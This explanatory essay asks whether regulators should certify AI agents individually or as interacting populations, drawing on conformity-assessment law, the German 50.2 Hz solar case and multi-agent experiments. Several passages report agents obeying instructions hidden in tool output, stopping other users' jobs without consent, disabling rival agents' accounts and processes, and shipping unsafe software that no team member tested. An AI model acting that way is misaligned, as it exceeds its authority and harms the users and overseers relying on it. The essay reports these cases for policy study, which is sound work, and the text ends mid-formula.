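# Should regulators certify AI agents individually or as interacting populations?

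## What does it mean to certify an agent, or a population of agents?

Certification is a formal statement that a defined object meets defined requirements. Governments have long used it for machinery and medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act applies much the same method to AI systems with high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The assessor examines one product before it goes on sale. An *agent* is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions through tools, with little human involvement between them. Agents increasingly act on other agents, which other companies built and run, so some harms may come from the way many agents behave together. An assessor who examines agents one at a time will miss those harms. Regulators could certify each agent, examine agents as interacting groups, or do some of both.

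Most new agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with the available tools, and the model uses the result to plan the next step. Two agents that share a model can still differ a good deal, because tools, permissions and instructions belong to the agent rather than the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act does not define "agent". An agent counts as an AI system, and the model inside it is a separate legal object, often from a different company.

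### Agents, configurations and populations

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and tested shopping agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which have since had successors. Each agent saw eight products of one kind in random positions and had to buy one for a customer with no stated preference. Individually, the agents did well on the kind of test an assessor might set. When the instructions did name a budget, a colour or a brand, the agents almost never got it wrong. They were a little worse at finding the lowest price. GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest of several otherwise identical items about 9% of the time when the price gap was small.

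Suppose millions of customers delegate their shopping to these three agents. Claude picked one Fitbit watch in 45% of trials and the other two models picked it in about 25%, so the watch's sales would depend heavily on which model customers used. No agent bought the Amazon Basics or Arrow staplers. When Google replaced a preview version of its model with the official release, demand shifted substantially between products, and a bias towards the bottom row of the page became a bias towards the top. Sellers can adapt too. When the researchers had another agent rewrite product descriptions using competitors' sales data, a single rewrite produced a significant gain in market share in a quarter of the experiments.

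These market shares are sums over separate trials in a mock shop where buyers never interacted, so the study cannot show what a live market of such agents would do. It does show that an agent can follow its instructions almost perfectly while its maker's choices, repeated across many users, shift market shares. Agents from rival companies may also converge on the same recommendations. When Bloomberg asked several shopping assistants in November 2025 what to buy mom for Christmas, Walmart's and OpenAI's both gave a bathrobe as their top suggestion, though Perplexity's proposed a photo frame (Fortune, 2025).

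A *configuration* is a group of agents that one provider or deployer links to serve one purpose, such as the stock, pricing and customer-service agents a retailer links to run its shop. (The provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work.) A *population* is a group of agents under separate control that affect one another, directly or through a shared market, network or resource. The buyers' and sellers' agents on a marketplace form a population, although nobody assembled them. Two buyers' agents can belong to the same population without ever exchanging a message, because when one buys the last discounted watch, the other can no longer buy it.

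Reid and colleagues classify deployments by how much governance the agents have in common. At one end is a configuration, in which a single organisation is in charge of every agent. At the other end, agents meet on the open internet under no common authority. The important middle case is a platform where many organisations bring agents and accept one set of rules. The agents on such a platform are still a population because no one controls them all, but someone does control which agents can join. It is unclear how many of these deployments exist yet. Deliberately linked agents were rare in the companies that the Australian team consulted in mid-2026. However, agents that buy things are already in service. Mastercard launched payments by agent in Australia in January 2026.

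### How conformity assessment works

*Conformity assessment* is the procedure a provider or an outside body uses to show that a product meets legal requirements before sale. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, defines the term more broadly as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled".

The maker can show that its product meets the requirements and sign a declaration, or an independent body with no interest in using the product can examine it and issue the statement. ISO/IEC reserve the word "certification" for the second arrangement, but people debating policy tend to use it for both. The looser usage suits AI because providers assess themselves for most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act. Self-assessment is cheaper and draws on the maker's knowledge of its own system, but it creates an obvious conflict of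 interest. An outside assessor is more impartial but usually knows less about the system. The difference matters less here because both examine whatever the provider submits, and a provider can only submit what it controls.

Certifying either an agent or a population relies heavily on technical standards. Laws usually state requirements in general terms, such as that a system must be accurate and robust, and standards turn these into something an assessor can check. Without a standard, the provider and assessor must argue from the law's general wording. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) explains that a provider that follows the EU's officially recognised standards is presumed to comply with the law.

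The result holds for the product as the assessor found it, so a large enough change requires a new assessment. Under the AI Act, such a change is a "substantial modification". In the current wording, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this means roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Changes to a learning system do not count if the provider specified them in advance. It is hard to tell which changes to an agent count, because agents build up memory and adjust to feedback without anyone releasing a new version. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently satisfy the Act.

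### The five parts of a certificate

Certification requires a defined object, a set of requirements, evidence that the object meets them, someone responsible for it, and a period of validity. Law and custom have settled all of these reasonably well for single products, but each is in doubt for a population of agents.

An ordinary certificate covers a named version of a named product, with a stated purpose. The ISO/IEC vocabulary also allows larger objects, including systems, services, organisations and "any combination thereof". In practice, a population is hard to certify because it has no fixed membership, and it has no version number because it changes whenever any member does. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents when security researchers examined it, and Reid and colleagues report that the researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners.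 An assessor who cannot tell how many independent parties are in a population can hardly describe it on a certificate.

Requirements are also harder to write for a population than for a single agent. One agent can be required to buy within the stated budget, but it is unclear what share of the market a Fitbit watch should have. Somebody would have to decide how much concentration, or how sudden a swing in demand, is too much, and which agents must change if the total exceeds that limit. Interaction does yield some requirements for individual agents. For example, *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) calls for test suites and certification to ensure that agents labelled as compatible with a shared protocol also behave compatibly. Today the label may mean only that their messages have the same format. Such certification would be useful, but agents that pass it can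 still bid up a price together.

To gather evidence on one agent, an assessor needs that agent, its documentation and a realistic test. To gather evidence on a population, the assessor also needs the other agents in it, and their owners may be competitors unwilling to hand them over. Reid and colleagues use the term "joint evaluation gap" to mean that no deploying organisation can, on its own, evaluate a combined system whose parts belong to others.

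The hardest question is probably who takes responsibility for what is certified. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system signs a declaration of conformity and so takes responsibility for compliance. A population of agents has no owner who could sign one. Each company can truthfully state that its agent met the requirements for that agent, but on the open internet no party has the authority to set rules for all the agents or order them to stop. A marketplace operator comes closest to being a responsible party, but only for what happens on its marketplace.

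How long a certificate should remain valid is a problem even when it covers a single agent. Under the AI Act, independent bodies can issue certificates for up to four or five years, depending on the kind of system, and can suspend or withdraw them earlier. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its evaluation on a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, it competes for scarce slots with dozens of agents from many providers, and the others have adapted their strategies. The test result is out of date even though the agent has not changed, so a rule that reopens an assessment when the *system* changes would not catch the problem.

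### Emergent behaviour, hidden defects and misuse

The main reason to look at populations is *emergent behaviour*, which a configuration or population shows but no member shows when tested alone. An agent that moves its owner's order to a cheaper supplier is working as intended. If very many agents respond to the same price signal in the same second, the combined surge in orders can destabilise the market, even though no single agent produces a surge.

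This differs from a hidden defect, which is a fault in one agent that earlier tests missed. GPT-4.1's failure to notice small price differences was a hidden defect until someone found it with a test that needed no other agents. It also differs from misuse, where a person sets out to cause harm with agents that may be working as designed. For example, a seller commits fraud by registering dozens of agent identities and having them vouch for one another to fake a good reputation.

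An investigator can often distinguish defects, misuse and emergent failures by examining what each agent received and how it responded. A response that broke the requirements for that agent points to a defect, and a person who intended the outcome points to misuse. If every response was acceptable on its own terms and nobody intended the result, the failure is emergent. Real incidents may combine these categories. In one scenario that Reid and colleagues construct, an attacker hides instructions in the output of a tool that many companies' agents use. Some agents obey the instructions, others pass them along in summaries, and within hours they are running at dozens of organisations. The attack is misuse, but obeying commands found in a data feed is also a defect in each agent that does it, and a stricter individual test could catch it. Only the spread depends on how the agents are connected.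 Individual certification can therefore prevent more of the trouble among agents than one might expect from the term "multi-agent failure".

Some joint effects can also be predicted from individual tests. Given the 45% figure and the number of people who use each model, an assessor could estimate the Fitbit's sales with simple arithmetic, as long as nothing else in the market reacted. Once sellers' agents start rewriting listings in response to what buyers' agents choose, that estimate no longer works, and someone has to observe both kinds of agents together.

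### Three meanings of "certifying a population"

Certification can mean testing each agent alongside others, approving a fixed configuration, or continuously supervising an open population. Proposals for "certification" may therefore involve quite different activities.

*Testing each agent among others* still certifies a single agent and uses the other agents only as part of the test. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an environment for this kind of test. Customer agents search for businesses, talk to the businesses' agents and make purchases, and the researchers compare the outcomes with simple benchmarks, such as always buying from the cheapest business that has the right items. Such a test is more demanding than a label that only describes an agent, such as the autonomy certificates that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes to help developers judge which agents will work well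 together.

The result of such a test may depend heavily on which other agents take part. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days with identical roles and rules. Four were each populated by a single company's model and the fifth by a mixture. Agents on the same model behaved differently in the mixed town than in the town where every agent used that model. The study had only one town per condition, so chance may explain part of the difference, but it is still a reason not to read too much into a pass with one set of agents. A certificate based on such a test can state only that the agent met the requirements alongside those particular agents.

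*Approving a fixed configuration* applies the same procedure to a larger object. The configuration has a parts list and an owner who can freeze it. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) sets out a similar workflow for groups of agents that share losses under a rule. The rule may interact with particular models in a way that makes the group collapse or push its losses onto the most exposed member, even if no agent intends this. The approval therefore covers the rule together with the exact model versions tested. The paper's list of events that can defeat the safety case includes model updates, changed prompts and collusion among the agents. Such an approval is still recognisably a certificate, but it could need frequent renewal because few commercial systems stay unchanged for long.

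*Supervising an open population continuously* means collecting data on how the agents behave together, looking for warning signs and stepping in when necessary. Unlike certification, it has no applicant and no moment at which the population passes. Product certification does include follow-up checks, which ISO/IEC call "surveillance", but these keep an existing statement of conformity valid, and an open population has no such statement. Only interaction testing and the approval of configurations resemble certification in the ordinary sense. Supervising an open population is more like policing a market, and it requires a point from which to observe the agents' interactions. A platform operator can observe interactions between the agents it admits, but Reid and colleagues find that the open internet by default has neither such a point nor anyone to run the monitoring.

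## Why can agents that pass alone fail together?

Agents that pass individual tests can still fail together in several ways. Two agents may have abilities that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. Many agents may do the same thing at the same moment. Agents may also react to one another's reactions until a small disturbance becomes a large one. Simple arithmetic can show how each happens and what a test of one agent leaves out.

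### Combination

Some harmful acts require two capabilities that can be split between agents. Suppose one company's agent reads messages from strangers and forwards their requests. Another company's agent can make payments but takes requests only from other agents. A stranger might be able to spend money through the two agents together, though neither would allow it alone. Similarly, *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that instructions hidden in outside text can do more damage when the system that reads the text also has powerful tools.

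In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) models the problem using only a list of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule lets whoever has certain capabilities obtain another. The *closure* of a set of capabilities is the set itself plus everything its holder can obtain by applying the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

The smallest example has three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, of which f is forbidden. The only rule is that u1 and u2 together yield f. One agent has only u1 and the other has only u2, so the rule applies to neither. Their closures are {u1} and {u2}, and both agents are safe. If they pool their capabilities, the rule applies and adds f. Nothing more can be added, so the closure is {u1, u2, f}, which contains the forbidden capability. This proves the theorem that two sets can each be safe when their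 union is not.

Spera calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and says the mathematics is not new. Logicians have long known of the effect, and security engineers have dealt for decades with intruders who combine individually harmless permissions. A provisional patent covers the paper's methods, which gives Spera a commercial interest in the conclusion that checking components is not enough. That doesn't affect the proof, which a reader can verify in a minute.

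The proof is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a general guarantee that safe agents make a safe group, but it doesn't show that any particular group is unsafe. It also assumes that the agents pool all their capabilities. Agents under separate control do this only if one will act at another's request. If the payment agent refuses requests that it cannot trace to its owner, the agents can't combine their capabilities in this way, and an assessor can check for that refusal by testing the payment agent alone.

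A computer can find the closure quickly once someone has listed the capabilities and the rules. Writing those lists is hard because nobody knows every harmful combination in advance. The alternative is to test combinations directly, but their number grows fast: 100 agents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Software engineers call this problem "feature interaction" and have methods for finding faults that only particular combinations trigger. Toxicologists face the same problem with mixtures of chemicals. Both usually know which components they are testing, whereas the membership of an open population of agents changes from day to day.

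### Correlated behaviour

Agents can also fail together without exchanging anything. Suppose 1,000 agents keep a market supplied with offers, and each withdraws on 1% of days. The market can still function if 50 withdraw at once.

If 1,000 agents each withdraw independently on 1% of days, the average is 10 withdrawals a day, and the chance of 50 or more on a given day is less than one in a billion billion. If all the agents instead respond to one trigger that occurs on 1% of days, the average is still 10 a day, but on three or four days a year all 1,000 withdraw and the market fails. A test of any single agent would find a 1% withdrawal rate in both cases.

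Weaker correlations also matter. If *n* agents each withdraw with probability *p*, and any two of them have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the daily total (the square of the standard deviation) is *np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). Because the formula multiplies *ρ* by *n* − 1, a correlation that is hardly noticeable in a pair of agents can account for most of the variance in a large population.

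| | Independent | Correlation of 0.05 | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal rate of any one agent | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Average withdrawals a day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 22 | 99 |
| Days on which two given agents both withdraw | 1 in 10,000 | 6 in 10,000 | 100 in 10,000 |

In the middle column, an assessor who watched two agents for 27 years would expect to see them withdraw on the same day about six times instead of once, so testing agents in pairs would not help much. The market fails on 1% of days even if only 60 of the 1,000 agents share a trigger.

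Correlation is dangerous when a system can absorb scattered failures but not simultaneous ones, as in the flash crash of May 2010, when many automated traders pulled back within minutes. It isn't harmful in itself. If a single withdrawal were enough to cause the damage, the independent agents would cause it almost every day, and the agents with a shared trigger would cause it on only 1% of days.

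Many AI agents run on the same few models, so the same inputs can make many of them fail. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this "monoculture collapse". The report covers agents inside one organisation, which can choose a variety of models, but nobody chooses the mix in a population. Variety may also provide less independence than it seems to, because leading models from different companies share much of their training data, as Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They were discussing safety checks within one agent, but the same reasoning applies to separate agents.

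### The 50.2 Hz problem

A rule that every unit obeys can trigger a joint failure. Europe's power grid runs at 50 hertz (cycles per second), and the frequency rises when generators supply more power than consumers use. Germany's connection rules once required solar installations on local networks to switch off when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. Such rules were meant to keep people safe. *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), from the grid operators' association ENTSO-E, explains that an unusual frequency can mean a local network has lost its connection to the main grid, and that generators keeping such a network live endanger people.

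The rule did no harm while there were few solar panels, but by 2011 there were enough to threaten the whole European grid. According to *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), about 9 gigawatts of solar power could have shut down at once on a sunny day, and the European grid held enough reserve to replace up to 3 gigawatts. ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012) puts the German capacity set to switch off at 50.2 Hz at about 14 gigawatts. The lower figure probably leaves out small rooftop systems. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from a German forum on network technology, also arrives at about 9 gigawatts when it counts only the 315,000 newer systems above 10 kilowatts.

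The rule required each inverter (the device that connects solar panels to the grid) to switch off at 50.2 Hz. The more inverters met this requirement, the more power the grid would have lost at the same instant.

ENTSO-E saw no severe risk in normal operation, because the grid's frequency rarely reaches 50.2 Hz. But it had passed that level in 2003 and again in November 2006, when the continental grid split into three parts. Wind farms that disconnected and reconnected around that frequency then brought some areas close to collapse. ENTSO-E concluded that the same event would have caused a total blackout with the solar capacity of 2012.

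Germany responded with the *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), or System Stability Ordinance, which made local grid operators refit existing inverters above 10 kilowatts by the end of 2014. Where possible, a refitted inverter would reduce its output gradually as the frequency rose. For older inverters that could only switch off, the operators set switch-off frequencies, for example at eight values between 50.3 and 51.0 Hz, and had to spread these evenly across the capacity in each zone. Owners were exempt if even this change required a new inverter.

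The ordinance sets individual requirements that someone has to derive from the population. Two identical inverters may have to switch off at different frequencies, one at 50.3 Hz and the other at 50.9 Hz, and each setting is correct only in relation to all the others. ENTSO-E went further and set a limit for the whole continental grid, allowing no more than 4,500 megawatts of generation in total to switch off at 50.2 Hz. It then proposed a share of that allowance for each country.

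Refitting the solar systems afterwards was slow, and FNN estimated that it would cost €65 million to €175 million. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reports that work on some 90,000 medium-sized installations ran late because it involved so many grid operators, owners, installers and manufacturers. Even after the German and Italian refits, ENTSO-E expected more generating capacity to remain at the old threshold than its limit allowed.

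DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem* argues that nobody could have found the fault by testing a single inverter, and that testing at system level would have revealed it. DNV sells such testing. The first claim is only half right, because a test of one inverter would have shown that it switched off at 50.2 Hz, as the rule required, but not how many other inverters did the same. For this kind of failure, a supervisor needs to know the trigger, which an individual assessment can supply, and the number of units that share it, which requires a register. A similar register for AI agents would be harder to compile, because a language model's triggers do not appear in any published standard and its developer may not know them.

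### Feedback

The solar inverters could also have made the frequency swing up and down. After they all switched off, the frequency would fall, they would all switch on again, and the surge would push the frequency back over the limit. DNV calls this a "yo-yo effect". To prevent it, the ordinance made inverters with a fixed switch-off point wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting.

Loops like this can form wherever one agent's output becomes another's input. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that small deviations can grow as language models pass text to one another, though the paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Researchers have since run experiments on interacting agents, but multiplication is enough to explain the basic mechanism.

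Suppose several retailers' agents buy from the same wholesaler, and each treats the others' orders as a sign of a coming shortage. Each agent orders 40 extra units for every 100 extra units the others combined ordered in the last round. Now suppose there are three agents, and an accident makes each of them order 10 extra units. Each sees 20 extra units from the other two and orders 8 extra. In the next round each sees 16 and orders 6.4, then 5.1 in the round after that. The disturbance dies out, with the excess down to about one unit each after ten rounds.

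If a fourth identical agent joins, each agent sees 30 extra units from the other three and orders 12 extra units itself, then 14.4, then 17.3. After ten rounds each orders 62 extra units, and after twenty about 380. The growth continues until budgets or empty shelves stop it. The loop's *gain* is the number that multiplies the disturbance in each round, so the disturbance grows if the gain is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Here the gain is 0.4 times the number of other agents, which is 0.8 with three agents and 1.2 with four.

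Testing an agent alone would show the same response, 40 units per 100, whichever group it later joined. That result is useful, but the assessor can't say whether 40 is too many without knowing how many similar agents there will be. In a group of 1,000, each agent's response would have to stay below about 0.1 units per 100. A certificate based on a trial with three agents would become misleading when a fourth joined, even if the fourth had an identical certificate.

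### When guarantees about parts carry over to the whole

Engineers use a rigorous method to build large systems from parts they verify separately. The strongest argument for individual certification is that regulators could use the same method for agents.

In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, each part of a system has a contract that states what the part will do if its surroundings behave in a specified way. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The agent guarantees never to exceed the authorised limit, assuming that another service supplies valid information about that limit. If someone separately proves that the service always does, the agent's guarantee applies to the two together, and nobody has to test every possible interaction between them.

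The conclusion depends on several conditions. The most basic is that each part keeps its contract. Second, every assumption must be ensured by another part's guarantee or a known fact about the environment. As Bensalem and colleagues explain, under the classical theory a guarantee no longer applies once its assumption fails. Third, the guarantees must together imply the result that matters for the whole system, a condition that *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states for groups of learning agents. For example, keeping every guarantee about refunds does not ensure that there is enough stock.

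Agents can also fail together when their promises depend on each other, even if neither breaks its promise. Suppose agent A promises to keep its price below €100 if B does, and B promises the same about A. If both charge €150, both have kept their promises. Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules* (2003) uses an abstract version of this case to show that the naive circular rule, which would conclude that both prices stay below €100, is invalid. One remedy is for each agent to promise to start below €100 and to stay there in every round as long as the other has done so in all earlier rounds. Both prices are then below €100 in the first round, hence in the second, and so on. Abd Elkader and colleagues (2015) use inductive arguments of this kind in a circular rule that they automated for software components.

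With suitable contracts, individual guarantees could prevent all three kinds of failure described above. The payment agent can guarantee to refuse requests it cannot trace to its owner. Each of *n* retailers' agents can guarantee that, when the others order extra, it will increase its own order by less than 1/(*n* − 1) of their combined increase. For the market that can bear 50 withdrawals, an operator could issue 50 permits and require every agent to hold one before it withdraws. No more than 50 could then withdraw at once, however closely correlated their behaviour. An assessor could check separately that each agent meets its part of the contract. Individual certification can therefore control joint effects if someone first works out what each agent must guarantee.

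A configuration can often meet the conditions, since one owner knows every part and can fix the contracts. An open population of language-model agents has more trouble, first because the agents may not keep their contracts. A conventional program can be provably unable to exceed a limit, but a language-model agent complies only with some probability. Bensalem and colleagues therefore use contracts that hold with a stated probability. If three parts each keep their contracts 99% of the time, all three do so at least 97% of the time. The same calculation is useless for large populations. If 1,000 agents each comply 99.9% of the time, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. Developers must also estimate the probabilities again whenever the language model changes.

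An operator could leave a margin by issuing only 40 permits, so that up to ten agents could break the rule without harm. That works well if agents break the rule independently. But if hundreds of them share a model, one flaw may make them all break it at once, which would far exceed the margin. It is safer to have the marketplace's own software reject any order from an agent without a permit, whatever the agent's reasoning. The software can't keep a crashed agent in the market, though, so this works better against harmful actions than against harmful withdrawals.

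Writing the contracts is difficult too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and verifying what agents do. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary descriptions into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 25% to 34% of the time. Human experts can write the contracts instead, but this takes skilled work for each new field. Only two of the studies verified systems of several agents, and both treated the group as a single machine. Verification also has a theoretical limit, because no algorithm can determine in every case whether a group of agents could force a given outcome when they remember the past but cannot see one another's internal state. Particular cases may still be solvable, and contracts are valuable partly because they avoid the general question.

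The assumptions are the greatest obstacle. Agents exchange free text, and Bensalem and colleagues warn that a series of messages can lead an agent to a false belief even if none of them contains a malicious instruction. Their framework covers one agent, and they call the extension to several "the most important unfinished business" in the field. A contract about actions partly avoids this problem, since software can enforce a refund limit whatever the agent believes. But the software must apply to every agent whose actions count towards the limit. A platform operator can ensure this for trades on its own platform, but nobody can on the open internet, so a certificate that depends on every other agent having a permit guarantees nothing there.

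## What have experiments with interacting AI agents found?

Researchers have run many experiments in which language-model agents work, trade or compete with one another. The groups usually did worse than a single agent given the same task, though some did better. In several cases, a well-designed test of each agent alone would have predicted the group's result, which matters for deciding whether to certify agents individually or as populations.

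### Teams with one owner

The order in which agents speak can change the final decision. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents judge 5,760 invented loan applications in the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. Each agent in turn read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one made the decision. The researchers changed only the order of the roles, keeping the model, instructions and applications the same.

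| Model | Orders tried | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

These figures come from the paper's full results. Its main text gives narrower, conflicting ranges of 67% to above 95% for the small model and 14 percentage points for the larger ones. Approval was lowest when the risk manager went first. With the larger models, the agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier mistake, so the first agent in effect decided for all four.

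The researchers also had the four agents judge each application separately and a fifth combine their recommendations. Order then no longer affected the results, but the small model approved 98% of applicants, including 95% of those with low credit scores. The larger Llama model still distinguished good risks from bad, approving 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high ones. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's full title that safety does not depend on model scale.

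When the four roles worked alone, their approval rates were much closer together, though Bajaj and colleagues give no figures. Testing each role individually would therefore not have predicted the 59-point spread, but testing the whole chain would have. A lender could fix the order and have an assessor examine that version. All three models date from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

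Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, used newer models and looked for a cause. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In each team, one agent acted as project manager and divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model, and the researchers repeated each set-up about 30 times.

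With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the others. It is therefore hard to predict how a team of agents will behave from a lone agent's score or from the team's score on a different task.

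Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Programmers with one module to write were less likely to run the finished program on real data. When they saw that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it. Across all the models, lone agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. This explanation worked less well for the news task. The behaviour labels may also be biased, because the Claude model that assigned them had access to each run's outcome.

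Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was for the project manager to write a safety specification and appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. The owner of a configuration can require this arrangement, but a population has no owner who could require it.

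Groups of agents can also fail to use what their members know. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. Facts known to all four pointed to the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of trials, and groups running on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%.

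However, working together sometimes helps. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21 using about a quarter as much computing. About half of the flaws the group found were in code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, they used similar amounts of computing per flaw. But only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the group found many that the independent agents had missed.

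### Agents that serve different users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to an open population by studying agents that work for different people and share something scarce. In one setting, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget. In the others, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, programmers' agents competed to get their changes into a software release, and personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip. Paliskara and colleagues compared these teams with a single agent that served every user. They wrote 77 scenarios and usually ran each one 20 times, with up to five models.

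The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message one another. The figures are percentages of the best achievable result. For the clinic, they are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient was rebooked.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent per user |
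|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the personal-assistant setting, when one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, the single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

Much of the trouble over the computing budget came from agents that did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. The personal assistants often placed the group's order too early. In at least 94% of runs, someone sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs.

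Fairly simple changes fixed many of these failures. Three extra instructions raised Opus 5's success at the clinic to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. For the computing budget, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent when they had a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value. A lead made no difference to the group orders, but a check in the ordering platform helped by blocking each order until the agent had read its messages. When the researchers repeated failed Opus 5 runs, 73% honoured the request with this check and 46% without it.

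Paliskara and colleagues chose requests that current models can handle individually, so an ordinary test of one agent would have revealed few problems. An assessor could catch the premature orders by testing one agent with a scripted message that arrives just before checkout. The inactivity would be harder to catch because it depends on how many other agents there are. The scenarios are artificial, and language models helped to write them. Claude models also judged whether agents had consented, and nobody checked those judgments against human ones. The main scores come directly from the logs, so they do not depend on those judgments.

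Agents with conflicting instructions can sabotage one another. Anthropic asked three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon treated one another's interference as deliberate. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Testing one agent alone on its ordinary programming job would have missed this behavior, because the agent would have had no rivals.

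### Investors that herd and investors that run

Investors *herd* when they ignore their own information and copy other people's trades. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a laboratory experiment on herding, replacing its 32 financial professionals with language models. Each trader received a private hint about what an asset was worth, saw the earlier trades and then decided how to trade.

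The models acted on their private hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models disregarded their hints because of earlier trades in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When they did, they tended to trade against the market rather than follow it.

Following others is sometimes the best choice, since their trades reveal what they know. When the researchers added guidance on maximising profit, the models let earlier trades override their own hints when this was profitable, though they remained reluctant to follow the crowd. The results also depended on seemingly trivial details, such as the colours of the signals. When red meant good news and green meant bad news, the models made very few rational decisions.

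An assessor could discover most of this with a single agent by giving it private hints and invented trading histories. The test would have to use the deployer's real instructions, because changing the instructions changed the behaviour. The experiment covers only herding in this narrow sense. Hansen and Lee did not examine the possibility that many traders act alike because they use the same model. The four models whose results they averaged are also now old.

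A run on an investment fund depends more directly on interaction, because whether an investor should leave depends on how many others do. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, simulated a fund with 50 investors, of whom 30 could withdraw early. An investor who withdraws receives 1. An investor who stays receives

2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*),

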